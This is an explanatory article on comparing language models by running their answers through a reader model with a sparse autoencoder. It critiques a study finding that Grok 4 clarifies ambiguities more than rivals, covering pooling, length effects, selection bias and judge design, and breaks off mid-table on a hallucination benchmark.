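# Explaining a model's distinctive behaviour from its outputs using sparse autoencoders

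## What is compared, and what a sparse autoencoder contributes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that reconstructs a language model's internal state from a few active entries in a large dictionary. Many of these entries match properties of text that a person can describe, such as a mention of dogs or a request for more detail. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, developed SAEs to examine the model whose internal state is being reconstructed. More recently, some have used SAEs to examine text. To compare several language models, they give them the same prompts and run all the answers through a separate open model with an SAE attached. The dictionary entries that are active more often on one model's answers suggest what sets that model apart.

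In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used the method to compare current models. They found, among other things, that xAI's Grok 4 clarifies ambiguities more often than nine other leading models. In that comparison, Grok 4 is the target model, whose distinctive behaviour the researchers want to find, and the other nine are the comparison models.

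Users often notice that a new model behaves differently from its rivals, but the developer keeps its weights (the numbers set in training that determine what the model computes) private. Outsiders can then study the model only by sending prompts and collecting answers. They usually turn to a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that produces a score, but a benchmark measures only what its designers thought to test. *Report Cards* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of mathematical ability in which models with similar overall scores had different strengths, some in theoretical problems and some in applied ones. Differences in manner are even harder to detect with benchmarks. For example, a mathematics score doesn't show whether a model has started asking users what they meant. Reading the answers would reveal this, but it becomes impractical as the number of questions grows, and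 Yang and colleagues note that people mostly do it on small samples to showcase surprising behaviour.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers called an activation. The activation carries a good deal of information about the token and its context, but people can't read it directly. Even the individual units, or neurons, are hard to interpret because they tend to be polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. In *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) say the likely reason is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by encoding each feature as a combination of neurons.

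An SAE tries to undo the mixing. It takes the activation x of one token and computes from it a longer vector a:

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

Here W_enc is a matrix and b_enc a vector, both of which the SAE learns in training, and σ is a simple function such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A second step, the decoder, then tries to recover the original activation:

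x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one entry of the dictionary. The decoder multiplies every entry by the corresponding number in a and adds up the results, so an entry whose number is zero contributes nothing. The SAE that Jiang and colleagues used has 65,536 entries.

Rebuilding x from a longer vector would be easy, and useless, if all the entries could be active at once. An SAE without any further constraint could simply memorise its training data, as Shu and colleagues point out, and separate nothing. The quantity that training minimises therefore includes a penalty:

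L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in a, times a constant λ that the designer picks. An entry that reduces the error by less than λ times its activation increases the total, so training pushes it towards zero. A larger λ leaves fewer active entries, which are easier to interpret, but makes the reconstruction worse. Some SAEs omit the penalty and instead keep the K largest activations, setting the rest to zero.

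The dictionary entries tend to have recognisable meanings, but this is an empirical finding and not something the formula requires. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) explain the intuition in *Position* by noting that a whole corpus may span a great many concepts, but a single sentence contains only a few. A dictionary with one entry per recurring concept can therefore rebuild most activations from a few entries. If each entry mixed several concepts, the dictionary would need many entries at once, if only to cancel out one another's unwanted parts.

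Researchers call an entry a feature (or a latent) and say that it fires on a token when its activation on that token is above zero. They show a language model some texts on which the feature fires and some on which it does not, and the model writes a short description of what the feature responds to, called the feature label. Peng and colleagues list a feature labelled "Byzantine Empire" that fires on English, French and Spanish passages, not all of which contain the term. Other features respond to how a text is written, and these matter more for the study of behaviour. Jiang and colleagues describe a feature labelled as the model being stuck in a repetitive output loop. When they searched a collection of texts for that property, conventional embeddings (vectors that summarise the meaning of a text) returned a document about repetitive loops, while the SAE returned one that kept repeating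 the same French phrase.

*FaithfulSAE* (2025), citing earlier work, reports that SAEs trained from different random seeds or with different settings often learn different sets of features. So it would be rash to treat a feature as a fixed part of a model, even the model the SAE was trained on.

### Known and unknown differences

SAEs have a discouraging record on other tasks. Peng and colleagues review two large evaluations from 2025. The first used 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and found that a classifier using SAE features did no better than one using the model's activations directly. The second covered 500 concepts and found that asking a language model whether a text contained the concept worked better than using the SAE. The first result is not very surprising, because an SAE computes its features from the activations and its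 reconstruction loses information.

In both evaluations, though, somebody had named the concept beforehand. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are useful when nobody can name it yet, because the dictionary is a ready-made list of things that might differ. Some of them developed a method of this kind, so they are not neutral. A language model that reads the texts can also propose candidate differences, and experiments are needed to show whether the SAE's candidates are better. Still, the distinction fits the case of the new model. Someone who already suspects that it is more cautious than its rivals can have a language model count the cautious answers, so an SAE is more useful to someone who has no particular suspicion.

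The list is long but finite, and the method cannot find a difference that corresponds to no entry. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) describes the SAE's training on an outside corpus as the step that generates the hypotheses, so they exist before anyone has collected the texts under study.

### The reader model

In most interpretability work, the SAE is trained on the activations of the model being studied. This is impossible when that model's weights are private, and comparing answers does not require it. Jiang and colleagues pass every answer through one "reader" model, which need not have written any of them, and record which SAE features fire. Their reader is Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, with an SAE that the company Goodfire trained on layer 50 activations from a collection of chatbot conversations. Because all the answers go through the same reader and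 SAE, the feature counts for different models are comparable.

Such a count refers to features in an SAE for Llama, not to features of the model that wrote the replies. One prompt in the Grok 4 comparison is a muddled riddle about a carton of six eggs that ends by asking how many eggs have left the basket. Grok 4 replies that the riddle never mentions a basket, goes through what the question might have meant, and asks for more context in case none of that fits. Suppose a feature labelled "asks for clarification" fires on this reply. Its activation comes from Llama's processing of the text, and would have been identical if a person or OpenAI's GPT-5 had written the same words, because nothing in the formula for a refers to the author. The firing is therefore no evidence that Grok 4 contains this feature. Grok 4 could have produced the same reply using an internal representation of ambiguity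 that resembles Llama's, or by a quite different process.

The choice of reader also limits what a comparison can find. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the available features depend on the data the SAE was trained on. They found existing descriptions for 61,521 of the 65,536 features in their SAE, and suggest that the rest may be missing because Goodfire removed a large share of the harmful features. If so, a model could stand out for a kind of harmful content that none of the remaining descriptions cover, and the comparison would miss it.

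### Texts, dispositions and causes

Three different claims can follow the words "Grok 4 is more cautious", and they need different evidence.

The most modest is that the texts differ: on the prompts in question, a larger share of the target model's answers have some property. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, give this a formula. Take a hypothesis h, such as "mentions feelings of paranoia", and let T(h, x) be the certainty, from 0 to 1, that h is true of a text x. For two collections of text A and B, the validity of h is

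V(h) = E_{x∼A}[T(h, x)] − E_{x∼B}[T(h, x)]

which is the average certainty over A minus the average over B. If 30 answers in 100 from one model ask for clarification, and 10 in 100 from another, V is 0.2. An SAE can suggest the hypothesis. To estimate T, a person or a language model acting as judge still has to go through the answers and decide which of them have the property.

A claim about a disposition goes further, because a disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across situations, including on prompts nobody has tried. If we call a model cautious because it asks for clarification, we predict that it will also be cautious in other ways, such as declining to guess the dose of a medicine. But the model may ask questions for another reason, for example because its developer rewarded it for keeping conversations going. Zhong and colleagues discuss a similar case in texts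 written by people. Women describing happy moments mention children and family more often than men do, but women may mention people of every kind more often, in which case the finding has little to do with family.

Yang and colleagues faced a version of this problem with language models. A description that captures a model's verbal tics could identify that model's answers to mathematics questions even if the description is wrong about its mathematical skills. To check their descriptions, they had GPT-4 Turbo paraphrase the answers, which removes much of the style. A language model then matched answers to models less accurately, and its accuracy fell more when it worked from a few sample answers than when it worked from the written descriptions. This supports the view that the descriptions captured something besides style, though the evidence covers only the specific skills tested, not character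 in general.

The third claim is that something in the model's training or internals causes the disposition. A habit of asking for clarification might come from examples in the training data, from the preferences of the people who rated earlier answers, or from an instruction that the developer puts before every conversation. In the last case, the same weights would behave differently without the instruction. Researchers cannot distinguish these causes by counting properties of the answers, and Zhong and colleagues warn that their system discovers correlations rather than causes. To test a cause, researchers have to change the prompt or the training data and see whether the behaviour changes, or compare the models' internals, which requires access to the weights.

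### Earlier work

Researchers had machines describe the difference between two bodies of text before they used SAEs to do it. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) showed the language model GPT-3 five texts from each of two collections and had it complete a sentence about how the second group compared with the first. Because five texts are a small sample, another model checked each candidate description on 400 random pairs and ranked the candidates. The researchers tested this on 54 tasks for which people had already described the difference. A version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters, without ranking or training to describe differences, came close to the human description in 7% of the tasks, counting the best of five attempts. Adding both raised this to 61%, and a version with 175 billion parameters reached 76%.

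The following year, Zhong and colleagues let users state a goal, such as learning about side effects, and assembled 675 problems from many fields, including comparing the outputs of two language models. Report Cards then applied language models to describing single models. A language model reads another model's answers a few at a time and keeps revising a written summary of the other model's strengths and weaknesses. VibeCheck, from the same period, has language models directly name the qualitative differences between models.

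Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) introduced SAEs to this line of work in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. Their method trains an SAE on text embeddings, selects the features that best predict some outcome, such as clicks on a headline, and has a language model state each selected feature as a hypothesis. They report twice as many significant findings as the methods they compared it with, using a tenth to a hundredth of the computation that recent language-model methods need. The selection step can use any statistical model, and *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) uses this flexibility to account for other variables that the researcher names. Jiang and colleagues apply their SAE to a language model's activations on each token instead of to one embedding per text. To compare models, they count how often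 each feature fires on each model's answers, without predicting an outcome.

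## From responses to a stated difference, step by step

To compare current models, Jiang and colleagues sampled 1,000 ordinary chat prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put the same question to two models and vote for the better answer. Each model answered each prompt once. Because the prompts are the same for every model, a topic that comes up often in them will come up often in all the answers, and will largely drop out when the researchers subtract one model's counts from another's. The choice of prompts also limits what they can find. A model that is unusually careful about medicines won't stand out if hardly any of the prompts ask about medicines.

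Models generate text partly at random, so a second response to the same prompt could read quite differently. The researchers therefore rely on totals over the whole set of prompts and conclude little from any single one.

### Reading and counting

The reader model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes each answer, and the SAE turns each token's activation into 65,536 numbers, one per feature. The interface that Jiang and colleagues used accepts at most 2,048 tokens, so they analysed only texts shorter than that. If a model often writes long answers, the comparison leaves out the longest ones.

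An answer of 300 tokens produces 300 values for each feature. To get a single value, the researchers use max-pooling, which keeps the highest one. If a_j(t) is the activation of feature j on token t, the pooled value for a response r is

m_j(r) = max_t a_j(t)

They then reduce this to a yes or no. The feature counts as present in the response if m_j(r) is above zero, which means that it fired on at least one token. (In the main text they state the rule as more than one firing token, but the appendix, which sets out the procedure in more detail, has at least one.) The share of model M's responses in which feature j is present is p_j(M). With a target model T and several comparison models C₁, C₂ and so on, the frequency difference is

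d_j = p_j(T) − max_k p_j(C_k)

so the researchers subtract the share of whichever comparison model has the highest. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a feature fires on 300 of the target's 1,000 answers, on 300 of one rival's, and on 50 from each of eight others. The rivals average about 78, so subtracting the average would give a difference of 0.22 and make the feature look distinctive. Subtracting the highest gives zero, which is the right result if the aim is to find what sets the target apart from all its rivals.

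The same rule makes it hard to find things that the target does much less often than its rivals. If nine rivals add warnings to about half their answers and the target adds them to a tenth, d_j is strongly negative and the feature ends up at the bottom of the ranking. Many other features also have negative scores, because d_j is negative even when the target is in the middle of the field. Finding behaviours that are unusually rare in the target would require a second calculation that compares it with the lowest rival. This problem doesn't arise with only two models, since a negative difference for one is a positive difference for the other. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares models two at a time and selects the features with the largest differences in either direction.

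### Giving the reader the prompt

Jiang and colleagues gave the reader model only the responses. Kempf and colleagues object that a response such as "Yes, you should do it" means something very different after "Should I hurt my friend?" than after "Should I help my friend?" Without the question, the reader model receives the same input in both cases, so no feature computed from its activations can distinguish them.

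Kempf and colleagues therefore put the prompt before the response. Llama computes each token's activation from that token and everything before it, so the same "Yes" can now activate different features depending on the question. This is important for dispositions such as caution, which often depend on how the answer relates to the request.

They feed the reader both the prompt and the response, but they also had to change the pooling to take the maximum over the response tokens only. If they had kept taking it over the whole text, any feature that fired on the prompt would have counted as present in both models' answers, whatever the models wrote, and the prompt could not have contributed to a difference in that feature.

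### Long and short answers

When asked why they chose max-pooling over averaging, Jiang and colleagues said they care mainly about how strongly a property is present at its strongest point in a text, and less about its average presence. A request for clarification, for example, usually takes up one sentence, so averaging over a long answer would make it hard to detect, whereas the maximum preserves it. They added that they had not investigated the alternatives thoroughly.

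The drawback is that a longer answer gives every feature more chances to fire. Suppose, for example, that a feature fires at random on one token in 1,000 in each of two models, independently of the other tokens. The chance that it fires at least once in an answer of L tokens is 1 − 0.999^L. If one model writes 200 tokens per answer and the other 600, the feature appears in about 18% of the first model's answers and 45% of the second's. This 27-point difference comes from length alone, and it is nine times the threshold that Jiang and colleagues use for selecting features. Even answers of 200 and 240 tokens would differ by slightly more than the 3-point threshold.

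The effect depends on how common the feature is:

| Chance of firing on each token | Share of 200-token answers | Share of 600-token answers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.0% | 5.8% | 3.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18.1% | 45.1% | 27.0 |
| 1 in 100 | 86.6% | 99.8% | 13.2 |
| 1 in 20 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0 |

The last row shows a second weakness. Once a feature fires in nearly every answer, the count no longer shows whether one model has more of it. A feature that fires on one token in 20 for one model and one in 40 for the other would appear in over 99% of both models' 200-token answers, although the first model shows the property twice as much. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), which examines how features respond to changes of language, script and wording, reports a related problem. Max-pooled values were close to 1.0 and did not cleanly separate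 the conditions, so the researchers used the last token instead.

Real features fire in clusters rather than independently on each token, which weakens the effect of length. A feature for Byzantine history will fire many times in an answer about Constantinople but never in one about bicycles, however long. But real answers can differ in length by more than a factor of three. In one pair of models that Kempf and colleagues compared, responses averaged 68.1 tokens for one model and 495.8 for the other. The invented feature would appear in about 7% of answers of the shorter length and 39% of answers of the longer.

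The SAE method did not report this large difference in length, but a rival method did, in which a language model reads the answers directly. A likely reason is that length affects the counts of many features, but none of them describes length itself.

Differences of this kind can be real but misinterpreted. If a model writes three times as much, a larger share of its answers may contain a caveat. It would be a mistake to conclude that the model is more inclined to add caveats, because the increase may only reflect the length of its answers. A researcher could check by comparing answers of similar length or by counting caveats per hundred words.

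Replacing the maximum with a sum or an average would not help by itself. Activations are never negative, so all three are above zero in exactly the same cases, and a yes-or-no count gives the same result. This also weakens the published reason for max-pooling, at least for comparing models, because the count discards how strongly a feature fired. Another kind of pooling could help only if researchers used the size of the pooled value or changed what the SAE receives.

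*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) describes keeping the N largest activations on each token and summing them over the text. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), Der, Kamath and Thompson summed each feature's activations over an answer and kept the 128 features with the largest sums. When they inspected the results, summing captured the general character of an answer far more reliably than max-pooling, which takes each feature's highest activation. This makes sense because many features respond to a particular word, and a single strong activation on that word can give such a feature a higher maximum than one that fires moderately throughout. However, a sum grows with the length of the answer.

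Der and colleagues prefer to average the model's activations over the whole answer, then encode the average with an SAE trained for this purpose. Every answer then has the same number of active features, regardless of length. In one of their examples, a model wrongly answers that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. In the new SAE, a feature for incorrect answers to this kind of puzzle fires. An ordinary SAE produces features about digits and numerical reasoning but none about the error. The researchers picked their examples to illustrate this contrast, so they don't on their own establish how common it is.

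In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 dictionary entries at random and tested whether each stood for a stable concept that a surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could not explain. When the SAE encoded averages over stretches of text, 34.8% of entries passed, compared with 17.2% for an ordinary SAE. They tested their SAEs on tasks such as retrieving documents and detecting reasoning, so it is not yet known whether the improvement carries over to comparing models. Researchers also can't simply feed averages into an existing SAE. When Der and colleagues did this, the reconstruction error was 0.355, compared with 0.097 for the SAE trained on averages.

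### From features to hypotheses

After the subtraction, Jiang and colleagues keep up to 200 features whose frequency difference is above 0.03. They have Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and cheap Google model, write a new label and a one-sentence description for each feature instead of relying on the existing labels. They give the model ten texts in which the feature fires, with the firing tokens marked, and ten in which it doesn't. They also tell it to consider the words before the marked tokens, because a feature that fires on a full stop may be responding to the sentence before it.

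Two hundred descriptions are still too many to be useful, and many overlap. For example, several features may fire on different parts of the same polite offer to help further. So the researchers use Gemini again, giving it each description with the feature's frequency difference, one text on which the feature fires and one on which it doesn't. They ask for at most ten distinct hypotheses describing the most significant and interesting differences. Each must describe a property that someone could look for in a single response without knowing which model wrote it. Gemini also lists the features behind each hypothesis, so a researcher can trace it back to the texts.

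This step involves more judgement than the earlier arithmetic. Gemini may disregard a feature whose description doesn't seem to match the marked tokens, and it decides what is interesting and which features belong together. A hypothesis can also be broader than the features it is based on. Suppose one feature fires on "let me know" and another on question marks near the end of an answer. Gemini might combine them into the hypothesis that the model asks for clarification, but the same features would fire on "Let me know how it goes! Any other questions?", which doesn't ask for clarification. So the features' frequency differences don't measure how often the stated property occurs.

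Kempf and colleagues follow the same steps but ask for 40 hypotheses, to match the number their rival method produces. They also have Gemini rephrase the results so that both methods' hypotheses read alike, since differences in wording might influence the later ratings.

### Checking the responses

Jiang and colleagues use Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge to measure how often the property actually occurs. The judge receives one hypothesis and one response at a time, writes a few sentences of reasoning, and then answers yes or no. In unclear cases it must answer no. Once it has judged every response from every model, the researchers take the target model's share of yes answers and subtract the highest share among the comparison models. They call a hypothesis valid if this difference is more than 1 percentage point.

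The judge does not see the prompt, which makes some hypotheses difficult to assess. For example, a response might ask which country the user lives in before explaining a tax rule. The judge can't tell whether this question shows care or inattention, because the user may have already named the country.

Kempf and colleagues give their judge, also Gemini 2.5 Flash, the prompt and both models' responses. The judge picks the response that shows the behaviour more strongly, or neither. They do not reveal which model is expected to show it more, and they randomly swap the order of the responses half the time in case the judge is biased towards the first one.

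The two kinds of judge measure slightly different things. Suppose both models use headings, but one uses six and the other two. A judge that reads each response alone will probably mark both as having headings, so the pair adds nothing to the measured difference. A judge that compares them can choose the response with six. Because the second judge is more sensitive to differences of degree, the two studies' percentages shouldn't be compared directly.

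### Frequency and accuracy

For each hypothesis h and each prompt i, Kempf and colleagues record a verdict J. It is 1 if the judge finds the behaviour and picks the model that the hypothesis names, −1 if it picks the other model, and 0 if it picks neither. From the verdicts on n prompts they compute two numbers:

f(h) = (number of prompts with J ≠ 0) / n

acc(h) = (number of prompts with J = 1) / (number of prompts with J ≠ 0)

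The frequency f(h) measures how often the behaviour distinguishes the responses at all. The accuracy acc(h) measures how often, in those cases, it identifies the right model. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

Jiang and colleagues report a single difference, and the same can be done with these verdicts by subtracting the share of −1s from the share of 1s. The share of 1s is f(h) × acc(h), and the share of −1s is f(h) × (1 − acc(h)). Subtracting the second from the first gives the combined score

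f(h) × (2acc(h) − 1)

Kempf and colleagues give an example in which two very different hypotheses get the same score. One has a frequency of 0.1 and an accuracy of 1.0, so its score is 0.1 × (2 − 1) = 0.1. The other has a frequency of 1.0 and an accuracy of 0.55, so its score is 1.0 × (1.1 − 1) = 0.1. On 500 prompts, the first behaviour distinguishes the responses 50 times and always points to the same model. The second distinguishes them all 500 times, but the verdicts split 275 to 225 between the models.

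These would lead to very different descriptions of a model. The first might be a readiness to give dangerous advice, which few prompts elicit but only one of the models ever shows. The second might be a slightly warmer tone. A ranking by the combined score would place the two side by side, even though somebody deciding whether a model is safe to release would want to know about the first.

The second score is also less precise than the first because it is the difference between two large, nearly equal numbers. If the 500 prompts are a random sample, the 95% interval is about 7 to 13 points for the first score and about 1 to 19 for the second.

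Rare behaviour is hard to measure even when accuracy and frequency are reported separately. Kempf and colleagues report 100% accuracy and 3.4% frequency for a hypothesis about harmful advice, so the accuracy figure is based on 17 of their 500 test prompts. If the true accuracy were only 80%, 17 correct verdicts in a row would happen about once in 44 attempts. The intervals given with the study's main results do not cover this uncertainty, because they describe how much scores vary between hypotheses.

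### Is a difference of one point real?

A hypothesis is called valid if the judged difference is above 1 point, but this rule does not account for sampling error. The counts would change somewhat with another 1,000 prompts from the same source, or with new answers to the same prompts.

Consider an invented comparison at the edge of the rule. Models A and B answer 1,000 prompts. On 60 of them only A's response has the property, and on 50 only B's has it. On the remaining 890 both responses have it or neither does, so these cancel out. The difference is (60 − 50)/1,000, or 1 point. For paired answers like these, with b prompts on which only A has the property and c on which only B has it, the standard error of the difference is

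√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

which here is √109.9/1,000, or about 1.05 points. The 95% interval is roughly twice this in each direction, so it runs from about −1 to +3. These answers are compatible with A having the property more often, with no difference at all, and with B having it slightly more often. If the two models were equally likely to be the odd one out, a split at least as uneven as 60 to 50 would turn up nearly 40% of the time.

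A gap just over the threshold would be little better. If there were no real difference between the models and their responses disagreed on 110 prompts, the judged difference would still exceed 1 point in the predicted direction about 15% of the time. Of ten such hypotheses, one or two would count as valid by chance. Narrowing the interval to ±1 point would take about 4,200 prompts.

The rule works better for rare properties. If only A's response has the property on 12 prompts and only B's does on one, the difference is 1.1 points and chance is a poor explanation. The same difference can therefore be strong or very weak evidence, depending on the size of the two counts being subtracted. Reporting those counts, b and c, along with the difference would let readers judge how strong the evidence is.

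Some of the hypotheses that Jiang and colleagues list as valid are close to the threshold, with differences between 1.2 and 1.4 points. Without the two counts, we can't tell how reliable these are, and it would be unwise to base an account of a model's character on them. Their main findings are differences of 20 points or more, which are too large to be due to sampling error. Even in the worst case, where the two models disagreed on all 1,000 prompts, the interval around a 20-point difference would be about ±6 points.

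### Choosing and checking on the same answers

The interval of ±2 points applies to a hypothesis chosen before anyone looks at the answers. This procedure uses the answers to choose hypotheses from tens of thousands of possible features, so chance differences are much more likely to be mistaken for real ones.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two models behave identically and that 10,000 features each fire on 20% of their answers. If the answers are independent, the observed difference for any one feature over 1,000 answers per model will vary around zero with a standard error of about 1.8 points. A difference above 3 points is unusual for any one feature, but about 470 of the 10,000 will show one, and the largest difference will be around 7 points. The top 200 features would therefore all clear the threshold, even though the models behave identically. Real answers to the same prompt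 tend to share features, which reduces the noise, and many features fire on far fewer than 20% of answers. Both facts reduce the problem but don't remove it.

Selection also exaggerates real differences. A feature with a true difference of 2 points and the same standard error will sometimes come out at 1 and sometimes at 4. The threshold of 3 keeps only the high results, so when the feature passes, its observed difference averages about 4 points, twice the true value. Subtracting the highest share among nine comparison models tends to make the difference too small, because the highest of nine noisy shares tends to be an overestimate, but there's no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

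The judge corrects only part of this. If Gemini has misunderstood a feature and the stated property is no more common in the target's answers, the judge will usually expose the mistake. But if the target happened to ask for clarification unusually often in this batch, the feature fires more often and the judge finds more requests, because the requests are really there. The verdict confirms that these answers contain more requests, but not that the next thousand answers would.

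New prompts can show whether a feature's difference is real or due to luck. Luck that helped a feature into the top 200 doesn't affect answers that weren't used in the selection, so the difference measured on those answers equals the true one on average. Kempf and colleagues generate their hypotheses from 1,000 prompts drawn from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and compute frequency and accuracy on another 500. They also run the judge on the original 1,000 to discard hypotheses that contradict the answers they came from. The share that survives is the acceptance rate, which they present as a check on consistency and not as evidence that a hypothesis will hold elsewhere.

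In the example where the responses disagree on 11% of prompts, testing on only 500 prompts widens the interval from about ±2 points to ±3. The wider interval is usually worth accepting because an unbiased estimate with a known margin is more useful than a narrower one inflated by an unknown amount. The held-out prompts also come from WildChat, so passing this test shows only that a hypothesis holds for more requests of the same kind. Testing whether the model is cautious in general would require other kinds of prompts too, including some where caution would make it less helpful.

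## Comparisons of released models, and the caution of Grok 4

For their main comparison, Jiang and colleagues gave the 1,000 Chatbot Arena prompts to ten models released in 2025. These were Grok 4, OpenAI's GPT-5 and open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek's R1, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. One Qwen version, known as "thinking", writes out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers used Grok 4, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro in turn as the target model.

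For Grok 4, four hypotheses passed the judge's check:

| What the response does | Difference in points | Nearest rival |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a polite, open offer of further help, often in its last line | +46.3 | GPT-5 |
| Asks for more context or details to clarify what the user wants | +45.6 | GPT-5 |
| Adds a disclaimer that the information may be unreliable or subjective | +20.4 | Qwen3-235B thinking |
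| Admits that it may have misread the user or missed what they wanted | +19.3 | Qwen3-235B thinking |

The differences are too large to be sampling error, and Grok 4 leads the other eight models by at least as much. A rival's share cannot be below zero, so Grok 4's own share must be at least as large as its lead. According to the judge, Grok 4 offered further help in at least 46% of its answers and asked for context in at least 45%.

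The wording of the hypothesis may explain the result, since it would be surprising if nearly half of all ordinary chat prompts were too unclear to answer. The hypothesis mentions polite phrases such as "let me know" and "feel free to provide it", so a judge could reasonably say yes to a response that fully answers the question and then invites the user to send more details. Jiang and colleagues also told the judge to ignore anything a hypothesis says about a user, which removes the part about the user's intent and leaves little except a request for details.

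### The egg riddle

The researchers illustrate the result with a riddle. Someone adds two eggs to a carton of six, takes one out and eats it, then removes a spoiled egg and immediately replaces it. The question is how many eggs have left the basket, although the only container in the story is the carton.

If the basket is the carton, two eggs have left it, the eaten one and the spoiled one. If the writer meant to ask how many eggs are left in the carton, the answer is seven (six plus two, minus the eaten egg, minus the spoiled egg, plus its replacement). If the basket is some other object, no egg has left it, because it never held any. Grok 4 gives a separate answer for each of the first two readings and ends with a request for more context and a promise to reassess.

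This is a sensible reply to a badly worded question. Its closing sentence alone would probably satisfy three of the four hypotheses, since it offers to continue, asks for context and allows that Grok 4 may have misunderstood. The four rows of the table may therefore describe the same habit several times. The two largest differences are almost equal, and the same model comes closest to Grok 4 in both, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. The judge assessed each hypothesis separately, so the differences don't show how often two hypotheses were true of the same answer.

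The hypothesis about misreading also seems less likely to describe admissions of error, because each model was replying to an opening message. The full wording of the hypothesis covers responses indicating that an earlier understanding was wrong, but the models had no earlier understanding to correct. The phrases quoted in it, such as "not what you meant", probably come from conditional sentences like "If that's not what you meant, let me know."

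### From closing lines to caution

The paper lists the four hypotheses and their differences in an appendix, but a summary table in the main text has only two entries for Grok 4, "clarifies ambiguities" at 20 points and "invites interaction" at 46. The hypotheses with differences near 20 concern disclaimers and possible misreadings. The hypothesis about asking for context, which "clarifies ambiguities" seems to describe better, had a difference of 45.6.

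The two larger differences average 46 and the two smaller ones average 20, so the researchers may have grouped the hypotheses in pairs. If so, the figure for clarifying ambiguities doesn't include the hypothesis about asking for clarification. The abstract keeps only the claim about clarifying ambiguities. In a summary for lay readers on the conference website, Jiang and colleagues write that Grok 4 "surprisingly expresses more caution around ambiguous queries".

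That last description adds a condition that the researchers didn't test, because they counted properties over all 1,000 prompts without separating the ambiguous ones from the clear ones. Suppose 200 of the prompts are ambiguous, and one model asks for clarification on exactly those 200. Another model ends 600 of its answers with "let me know if you meant something else", whether or not the prompt is ambiguous. The second model would come out 40 points ahead, although only the first responds to ambiguity. Counting the two kinds of prompt separately would show the difference, because the second model's rate would be about 60% on both.

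The word "caution" is also too broad for what the judge counted. People might call a model cautious for asking a question and waiting for the reply before answering, for saying when it is unsure, or for refusing harmful requests. A model can do any of these without the others, and it can add a stock closing line without doing any of them. In the egg example, Grok 4 answered under two readings without waiting for a reply, then invited a correction.

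The disclaimers are the best evidence of caution among the four findings, but even this evidence is mixed. The hypothesis covers statements about reliability, such as "not a doctor", and statements about subjectivity, such as a note that some suggestions are "subjective ideas". Warning that you are not a doctor is a precaution against possible harm, while calling a list of party themes subjective is just polite. Because the judge could say yes to either, we can't tell how much of the 20.4-point difference comes from warnings.

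### What other measurements show

Independent tests have examined asking, withholding and refusing, though not all include Grok 4. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) is the closest test for clarifying questions. It used 1,000 factual questions from the AmbigQA dataset, 575 ambiguous and 425 clear. For example, "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because different actresses played her in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. A judge model labelled each response as an answer, a refusal, a clarifying question or a combination of these.

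The ten models in that study typically answered more than 95% of questions. Anthropic's Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. When Su and Cardie asked the models outright whether a question was ambiguous, most recognised ambiguous questions fairly well, often 60–80% of the time, so a failure to notice ambiguity does not fully explain how rarely they asked for clarification. However, they also called many clear questions ambiguous.

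Su and Cardie did not test Grok 4, and their models were older ones, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so their figures neither confirm nor contradict the Grok 4 result. Still, the highest rate they found was about 5%, on questions chosen partly for their ambiguity, while Grok 4's rate was at least 45% on ordinary chat prompts. Grok 4 may really ask more often, but the judge in the Grok 4 comparison probably also counted closing invitations as questions, which a stricter judge would not do. Running Grok 4 on Su and Cardie's 1,000 questions would help separate these explanations and would show whether it asks more often when a question is ambiguous.

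Agents that search the web also tend not to ask clarifying questions. *InteractComp* (2025), a benchmark that gives such agents ambiguous queries, reports that their search performance improved sevenfold over 15 months while their ability to resolve ambiguity by interacting stagnated. Forcing them to interact greatly improved their results. Grok 4 would therefore be unusual if it did ask useful questions without being forced to.

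A test of withholding answers does include Grok 4. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, gave models 6,000 difficult factual questions and told them to answer only if they were confident. Their hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions that a model did not get fully right:

hallucination rate = wrong / (partly correct + wrong + not attempted)

Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, with hallucination rates of 64% for Grok 4 and 81% for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.1 had 36% correct and one of the lowest hallucination rates. Jackson and colleagues also report an index, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, on which Claude Opus 4.1 scored 4.8. From these figures we can work out roughly what each model did with all 6,000 questions:

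| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 31% | 33% |
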